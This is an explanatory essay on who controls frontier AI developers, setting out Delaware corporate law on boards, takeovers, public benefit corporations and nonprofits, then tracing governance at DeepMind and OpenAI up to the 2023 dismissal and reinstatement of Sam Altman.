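# Who controls private AI developers with dangerous capabilities: boards, takeovers and government arrangements

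## How a company is controlled, and who can stop a release

A few private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Some of these models have dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons, which could cause large-scale harm if somebody misused them or the developer lost control of them. Governments have begun to regulate the field, but the companies still largely decide whether to release a model, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Who makes this release decision depends on who controls the company. Since DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014, founders have tried several arrangements to keep investors, buyers and their own successors from abandoning a safety mission. These arrangements all rest on ordinary company law, and their most recent test is Anthropic's stock market listing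 of November 2026.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, is an example of a model with dangerous capabilities. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also combine such flaws into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as a primary reason why Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations.

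### Why a release is not an ordinary product decision

A board that considers only shareholders' returns will tend to accept a higher risk of misuse from an AI model than the people exposed to that risk would. When a phone maker sells a bad phone, it loses customers and its shareholders bear most of the loss, so their interest in profit encourages care. But if someone uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the attack harms the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought anything from the developer and have no vote in it. The developer may face lawsuits and lose business, but the damage could be many times larger than what the developer pays.

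Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), it cannot take them back, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Users can also remove its safeguards or train it further to strengthen the abilities that worried the developer. If the developer later issues a repaired version, nobody has to install it, and an attacker who relies on the flaw has reason to keep the old one.

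A developer that keeps the weights and lets customers reach the model through its own servers has more control over how the model is used. It can filter requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, though it can't reverse an attack that has already happened. But Seger and colleagues also set out the case for openness: outsiders can examine an open model for themselves, and control over AI does not become concentrated in a few firms. A restricted release leaves one company choosing who gets a powerful tool, so who controls that company matters whether or not it releases the weights.

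For choices like these, the timing of a veto matters as much as its existence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome, with some accountability if they fail to act. By that definition, a power to complain afterwards does not count as control. The paper finds that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Inside the company, who can stop a decision depends on how the law divides power among three groups.

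### What shareholders, directors and the chief executive decide

Delaware company law governs Anthropic and many other large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the company's charter assigns some of that power elsewhere. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the filed founding document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Boards meet only from time to time, so they appoint officers, led by the chief executive, to run the daily business.

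Shareholders elect and remove directors, and they vote on a few large matters such as mergers, a sale of nearly all the assets and changes to the charter. They do not vote on products, so unless the charter provides otherwise, even a shareholder with 90% of the votes cannot order the company to release or withhold a model.

In 2015, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, struck down a bylaw that gave shareholders the power to remove officers. Bylaws are internal rules that rank below the charter. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* explains that choosing officers is among a board's most important functions and that the bylaw would have interfered with it. More broadly, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), bylaws can govern procedure but cannot dictate particular business decisions. A shareholder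 who wants a different release policy therefore has to replace the directors.

The chief executive can stop a release, usually within minutes. The board can also stop one, by voting to halt it or by replacing a chief executive who refuses. It can delegate this power to a committee of directors, which then acts with the board's authority. In practice, management often decides first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the chief executive and a safety officer decided on deployment, then told the board their decision before going ahead.

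A board depends heavily on what management chooses to show it. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so a director who reads a reassuring summary and asks nothing further is usually safe from liability. But the Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* also lets a director examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company objects, it must prove that the purpose is improper. A worried director could use this right to read the raw test results for a new model.

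A single director usually cannot stop a release. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum (the minimum for a valid meeting) and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws require more. If the other six vote to release a model, a director who thinks it too dangerous is outvoted. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this sort of arrangement with a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. A charter could come close to that by requiring a unanimous vote for certain releases, or by giving one director extra votes, which Delaware allows. Without such a clause, the dissenter can only argue or resign. The other six cannot remove the dissenter if the company is a Delaware corporation with shareholders, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains.

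### Fifty-one shares out of a hundred

A hypothetical company has seven directors and 100 shares with one vote each. Its board has adopted a policy against releasing any model with serious hacking ability to the general public. A buyer who dislikes the policy acquires 51 shares. Under Delaware's default rules, the buyer can then replace the directors, and the new board can repeal the policy, all in one day.

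1. The buyer signs a written consent removing all seven directors. A majority of the shares entitled to vote can do this without giving any reason, and the law requires no meeting and no advance warning to the other shareholders.
2. The same document names seven new directors. Replacing the whole board matters here, because a majority acting in writing may elect directors in place of the annual meeting only if every seat up for election is vacant and the consent fills them all. It also leaves no old director in office to fill the empty seats.
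3. The new board meets and repeals the release policy. If the chief executive objects, the board appoints another.

The holders of the other 49 shares receive prompt notice of what has happened. They had no say in it.

Lawyers call the first two steps a change of control, meaning any event that gives a new person or group the power to choose a company's directors. Neither step changes the charter. Banking regulators check whether somebody buying a bank is fit to own it, but Delaware company law requires no such check on the buyer of a company that develops dangerous models.

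The example is slightly simplified. Many listed companies bar written consents in their charters, so the buyer would have to wait for a shareholders' meeting to get the same result. The default rule gives each seat to the candidate with the most votes, so the buyer's candidates win all seven seats by 51 to 49. A charter can instead provide for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. The 49 shares then carry 343 votes (seven for each share), enough to secure three seats if their holders coordinate. The buyer still wins the other four seats, and four directors can repeal the policy.

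A staggered board is a better defence. Suppose the charter divides the seven seats into groups of two, two and three, and only one group comes up for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a sitting director only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The buyer wins two seats at the first annual meeting and reaches a majority of four at the second. *Doubling Down on Plain Language*, a 2017 law review article, describes the staggered board as widely considered the most potent takeover defence for a listed company, because a hostile buyer has to win two elections in a row. This delays a change to the release policy by a year or two, which is a long time in AI, but it doesn't stop the buyer from eventually winning control.

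A buyer may also need fewer than 51 shares. Small shareholders often don't vote, and if only 80 of the 100 shares are voted, 41 are enough. Under Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest, someone with only a third of the votes can count as a controlling shareholder if they also have managerial authority over the company and, in effect, the power of a majority owner.

### Votes without money

So far each share has carried one vote and an equal claim on profits, but neither is compulsory. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue several classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, as set out in its charter.

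If the founders instead hold ten shares with ten votes each, and investors hold the other ninety with one vote each, the founders have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with a tenth of the shares. Someone who bought all the investors' shares would own 90% of the company, but the founders would still outvote them in every election.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Alphabet, together control 52.7% of the votes at the company, which owns Google and Google DeepMind. Most of those votes come from super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each. At the annual meeting in June 2026, other shareholders put forward ten proposals. According to Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks company boards, one concerned the board's oversight of AI and another would have given every share a single vote. All ten failed, and the founders had enough votes to defeat any they opposed. Super-voting shares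 make a company very hard to take over, but they protect the founders' decisions whether or not those decisions are cautious.

A charter can also give a special class of shares the right to elect certain directors. Suppose a body of trustees holds one special share that elects four of the seven directors. The buyer of 51 ordinary shares can replace only three, because only the holder of the special share can remove the other four without cause. This works even if the trustees have no stake in the profits. Anthropic built its Long-Term Benefit Trust on this principle, and the trust's shares carry only a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

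Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a charter amendment starts with a board resolution and then needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares. In the simple company, the buyer controls the board and holds 51 votes, so it can remove a charter provision almost as easily as a policy. The buyer's power is more limited in two cases. If an amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class gets its own vote, and the trustees in the example can refuse. If the charter requires, say, two-thirds of the votes for some change, removing that requirement also takes two-thirds, which leaves the buyer 16 votes short.

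If a company's board can repeal its release policy, a new board can too. To survive a change of control, the policy, or the power to choose the directors who apply it, must be protected from an ordinary majority vote. This protection is the main thing to look for in any company that promises to put safety first.

### The public benefit corporation

Other rules cover what directors are supposed to aim for. In an ordinary Delaware company, that is long-term value for shareholders, and directors may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so serves that aim. The law firm Potter Anderson cites a 2010 ruling on the classified advertising site craigslist, in which the court held that directors who had chosen a for-profit form were bound by its duties.

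Since 2013 Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is still a for-profit company with shareholders. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...".

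Directors of a public benefit corporation can cite public safety as their reason for withholding a model, even if releasing it would have been profitable. Directors of an ordinary company could probably defend the same choice, but they would have to argue that a catastrophe would ruin the shareholders too.

The form does much less to make a reluctant board hold back a release. The statute requires directors to balance competing interests but sets no weights for them. A director meets this duty by making a decision that is informed, free of personal conflict and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few release decisions would fail that test, because there is nearly always some reason to release, such as the model's usefulness to defenders or a rival's imminent launch of a similar one. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

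The people at risk cannot enforce the balancing duty. The Delaware Code provides that the public benefit provisions create no duty to outsiders, so a hospital that suffers an attack has no claim under them, though it may have one under other laws. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

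For a valuable company, those thresholds are far apart. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $2 billion, and only founders and major investors are likely to hold that much. Once the same company lists, a stake of $2 million, or 0.002%, is enough to sue. Listing therefore lets many more people sue, but all of them are still investors, and they could just as well complain that the board gave too much weight to the mission and too little to their returns.

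At least every two years, a PBC must also give its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit, measured against standards that its own board selects. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outside party check it, though the charter or bylaws may.

Shareholders can also vote to stop being a public benefit corporation. Until July 2020 that took two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares. Delaware then lowered the requirement to a simple majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold (Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations*, 2020). Lawmakers wanted to make the form more attractive by making it easier to enter and leave. In the company with 100 shares, the new board could propose the change and the buyer could pass it with 51 shares, making the company an ordinary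 corporation. The buyer would have little need to do this, though, because the balancing duty is loose enough that the new directors could repeal the release policy, record their reasons and keep the company a public benefit corporation.

### The nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so no one can take control of it by buying a majority of its shares. Its members elect the board or, often, the directors choose their own successors. The nonprofit may earn money but must spend it on its stated purpose.

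A charity has no owners, so somebody else has to hold its directors to its purpose. In the United States this falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity and ask a court to stop its directors from diverting its assets to other ends. This power comes from charity law, but company law can also involve the attorney general. Under the Delaware Code, anyone who asks the Court of Chancery to put a custodian in charge of a charitable corporation must send the attorney general a copy of the application within a week.

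An attorney general's power to enforce a charity's purpose is a stronger check than anything in the PBC statute, because the attorney general acts for the public and needs no stake in the company. The power is also narrow. An attorney general can ask whether a charity is still pursuing its mission and whether it received a fair price for what it sold. It is much harder for the office to take up the question of whether a particular model is safe to release, and it would rarely hear of the decision in time.

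By default, a majority of a nonprofit's directors can amend its charter without anyone else's approval, whereas a company with shares would need a shareholder vote. Only the charter itself or the attorney general can prevent this. A nonprofit can also own a commercial company and appoint its directors. The attorney general then has authority over the business only indirectly, through the parent's duty to use its votes for the charitable purpose. Delaware does not let a nonprofit merge with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so a charity that wants to bring in investors through a PBC has to keep the two separate and set out in writing how much control the charity retains.

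## DeepMind's sale and OpenAI's founding, 2014 to 2019

### Google's promises to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. According to The Guardian, Google agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. The agreement was the first prominent attempt to attach a safety condition to the ownership of an AI developer.

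Outsiders had almost no way to check whether Google kept this promise. They learned of the ethics board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Ten days after the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether DeepMind had insisted on the board as a basic precaution or because it feared for humanity's survival. Three years later, senior DeepMind staff had confirmed that the board existed, but the company would not tell The Guardian who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. The board may have done useful work in private, but outsiders could not identify any decision it had stopped.

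DeepMind itself also promised never to share data with its parent company. This mattered most for Streams, an app that gave hospital staff real-time information about their patients. In 2018 DeepMind's founders announced that Google itself would take over the app, after which the promise would not protect much. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* described the move as an apparent weakening of the commitment.

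### Why a sold company can rarely hold its buyer to a promise

A clearly worded promise in a sale contract can still be very hard to enforce. Suppose a buyer promises never to use a company's technology for weapons, buys all its shares and changes its mind five years later. The company could sue for breach, but the buyer now chooses the directors, who decide whether to sue. The buyer can also have them agree to cancel the clause, since the parties to a contract are free to change it. DeepMind was a British company, and English law lets shareholders remove a director by majority vote.

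The former shareholders have a better case if the buyer made the promise to them. But courts usually compensate a breach of contract with money, and the shareholders would struggle to show a loss because the buyer has already paid them. They could instead ask a court to stop the weapons work, if they learn of it in time and are still willing to pay for a lawsuit. Some of them may work for the buyer by then. The people whom the weapons might harm usually have no claim under the contract.

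The founders can still threaten to resign and take their researchers with them. This threat is strongest just after the sale, when the staff are most of what the buyer has paid for. It weakens as the buyer learns the technology and hires its own experts. Longer-lasting protection requires someone outside the buyer's control to hold a power the buyer can't cancel, such as a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions and often belongs to a government.

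DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal, in an account repeated by The Verge Today. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It owned DeepMind and covered its large losses, so DeepMind had little to bargain with apart from its staff.

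Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. Such a board can catch mistakes by DeepMind's researchers, but it is poorly placed to restrain Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

### The pledge on weapons

Google made a more public promise in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its AI contract with the US Department of Defense. It let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

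Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and the head of Google DeepMind, wrote the post explaining the change with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead in developing it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the replacement was vague enough to allow military weapons.

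Google could easily remove the weapons language from its AI principles because it was only company policy, but the principles were public, so people noticed at once. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) used screenshots of the old page to show what Google had removed. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the ethics board that Google had promised in 2014.

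### A nonprofit to compete with Google

Google's lead in AI was one reason for founding OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails from a later lawsuit between the two men.

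In June, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unconnected to what they built, and he thought that whoever ran the team should probably not sit on the governing board. Both ideas would have kept the people who approved a release separate from those who gained from it.

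OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. A month earlier, Altman had emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would mention this rule. Musk replied that he would probably prefer an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange.

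Altman's plan is an early example of a company's founders writing a release veto into its bylaws. The board would have had to approve the release of a dangerous technology in advance. But the board could normally change the bylaws, and someone would still have had to recognise that a technology was dangerous enough to need its approval.

### The 2017 dispute over control

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress required far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. In July, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that the hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, would cost less than $10 billion. Musk and the other founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it.

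Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. In a September 2017 email, he proposed appointing four directors himself, while ordinary shareholders would fill three seats, intended for Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

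The rule for adding directors made that dilution much less certain. Musk proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment. His four appointees on a board of seven could therefore have kept their majority for as long as they wished, although Musk may well have intended to give up control.

Sutskever and Brockman made a similar objection a week later. They told Musk that his structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he currently intended. Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much.

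Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. His funding gave him a lot of leverage, even though a nonprofit has no shares to buy. He gave about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk saying that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered the gap. Musk then suggested making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

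Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish while Musk was suing it. Musk's emails are good evidence of the terms he wanted, but the other founders' motives are harder to establish. Musk's lawyers pointed to a private note in which Brockman wrote that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that the founders turned down Musk's terms because they did not want to deceive him. A jury found in 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle what the founders' motives were.

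### The Charter and the promise to help a rival

In 2018, OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles, not a legal charter in the sense of a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

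This was an unusual promise for a company. Two developers racing each other may both skip tests that each would prefer to run, and if one steps aside, the leader can slow down. The promise also included a rough numerical threshold, which most corporate principles lack.

In practice, though, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close to AGI, was ahead of OpenAI, shared its values and took safety seriously. If OpenAI wanted to keep competing, it could deny any one of these and still claim to be following the Charter. The Charter left the details to later "case-by-case agreements" and gave a rival no obvious right to demand help. The promise therefore depended on OpenAI's leaders judging a competitor generously when they had most to lose.

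*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, does not include the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could still lead to a pause, but Altman does not specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

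### GPT-2

The Charter also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less of its research. An early case was GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent passages of text. OpenAI was unsure how the model would affect society, so in 2019 it released only smaller versions at first and held back the full version until later that year.

OpenAI made this choice on its own authority. No law required it to withhold the model or consult anyone before releasing it, and outsiders could not appeal the decision, whether they wanted the model released or withheld. The staged release still allowed OpenAI to publish the full weights later.

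Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced". He credits the episode with leading OpenAI to what he calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. Waiting was not necessarily a mistake, even though the model proved fairly harmless, because OpenAI did not know this beforehand and the delay lasted only months. But a company that has been wrong about one danger may find it harder to convince its staff and customers of the next one.

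### The capped-profit company

OpenAI still needed billions of dollars, so in March 2019 it set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners invest and normally stay out of management. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP, and investors and employees were limited partners. Someone who bought every investor's stake would have gained a large claim on profits but no power to choose a director.

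The second safeguard was a limit on investors' returns. OpenAI (2019) announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that anything beyond this would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap was partly a way to share the benefits of AGI and partly a safety measure. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that with unlimited returns, the company might have an incentive to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Suppose the same investor compares a cautious plan that pays $1 billion for certain with a gamble on an early release that has an even chance of paying $5 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $2.5 billion on average, so an investor who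 cares only about the average prefers it. With the cap, the gamble pays at most $1 billion and is worth $500 million on average, so the investor prefers the cautious plan.

This only works when the investor's return is close to the limit. If the cautious plan pays $100 million and the gamble has an even chance of paying $500 million or nothing, the gamble is worth $250 million on average with or without the cap. Most startups never multiply an investment a hundredfold, so for much of OpenAI's life its first investors could have had the same reasons to hurry as investors in any other company. In the larger gamble, the cap also shifts the incentive to gamble from the investors to the nonprofit, which gets nothing from the cautious plan but $4 billion if the gamble succeeds, so its directors would have to give up the chance of that money for the sake of the mission.

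OpenAI could also change the cap. In the blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the limit to 1,000 times, given that it had already turned from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company. OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples for later investors, but The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would pass 1,000 times after thirteen increases. OpenAI instead removed the caps when it restructured in 2025.

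The arrangement attracted $1 billion from Microsoft in July 2019, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Microsoft invested after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to, and would refuse if licensing went against the mission. OpenAI had the right to refuse on paper, but using it would have meant disappointing a company whose money it needed.

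Investors and employees also signed agreements that opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came before their returns. This gave the Charter some legal weight that it had lacked in 2018, because an investor who had signed would struggle to challenge the board in court for withholding a profitable model for safety reasons. But the agreements gave the public no way to make the board withhold a model.

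That decision stayed with the nonprofit's board, which in March 2019 had eight members. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. Only a minority of directors, at most three of the eight, could hold financial stakes at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI named payouts to investors and employees as one such conflict, but did not say whether releasing a profitable and risky model would also count. The board's power over the company's management went untested until November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive.

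## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

By November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, who held no shares in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Four days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

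Much of the evidence about the board's reasons came out in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which ended without any finding on which witnesses to believe.

### What the board did not know

OpenAI's board could not stop the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 because it did not know about it beforehand. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had told it about the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits Toner's.

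OpenAI and Microsoft had also set up a Deployment Safety Board, a separate body that reviewed risky models before release. According to Local News Matters (2026), Toner testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without this body's approval and that the directors did not know beforehand. She said that OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a review in November 2023, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one.

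The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo is hard to establish. Sutskever had told the independent directors that Altman lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about a colleague's view of the review. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him under oath in October 2025, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through a review or whether Altman had opposed one. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had relied on Murati's account and had never spoken to the colleague.

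The accusation, if true, matters even if GPT-4 Turbo was harmless, because a director who can't rely on the chief executive to say which models need a review has little chance of stopping a dangerous one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct, however safe the model proved to be. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

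Altman disputed this at the trial, saying there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

### A majority of four

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He did not consider it feasible until several directors left in quick succession, because most of the board had seemed too friendly to Altman before then. OpenAI did not publish a vote tally, but if all six directors had taken part, removing Altman would have needed four votes, and all of his critics would have had to vote for it.

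In the autumn the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". The memo suggested colleagues the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

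The majority was also fragile. In October Toner had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. This risk could help explain why the four directors moved so fast, although Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

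### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman that he was being dismissed (Fortune (2023)). OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. It named Murati as interim chief executive and said that Brockman would step down as board chair but keep his job. Brockman quit the same day, and the news site The Information reported three more departures, including that of the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

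Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. She had a point in principle, since the nonprofit's stated duty was to humanity and not to the survival of its business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not think they applied that weekend.

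On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported, and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's other employees. The staff were already in revolt, with more than 700 taking part by the count of Gadinis (2026), and nearly the whole company threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever joined them on Monday, saying that he deeply regretted his role in the dismissal and would also quit if the board stayed, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

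On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman rejoined the board only in March 2024, when OpenAI also added a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony executive and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the "safety experience" of the old ones.

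### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. It did not publish the report itself, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the old board's public explanation was accurate and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the firm, the directors had hurried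 and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns.

This is fairly close to Toner's account. In the testimony that reporters described, she said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She did not say that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Withholding that information was arguably both a breakdown in trust and a safety problem, because the board needed it to do its job. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) reports that she and McCauley responded to the review by saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

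Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence on safety reviews, because they have only the summary. The committee that hired the firm was part of a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

### Why the board lost

The board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive worked. Altman lost his job the same day, no shareholders could vote him back in, and even the review that cleared the way for his return accepted the board's right to remove him. The board was still defeated because OpenAI could not function without two groups that did not answer to the board.

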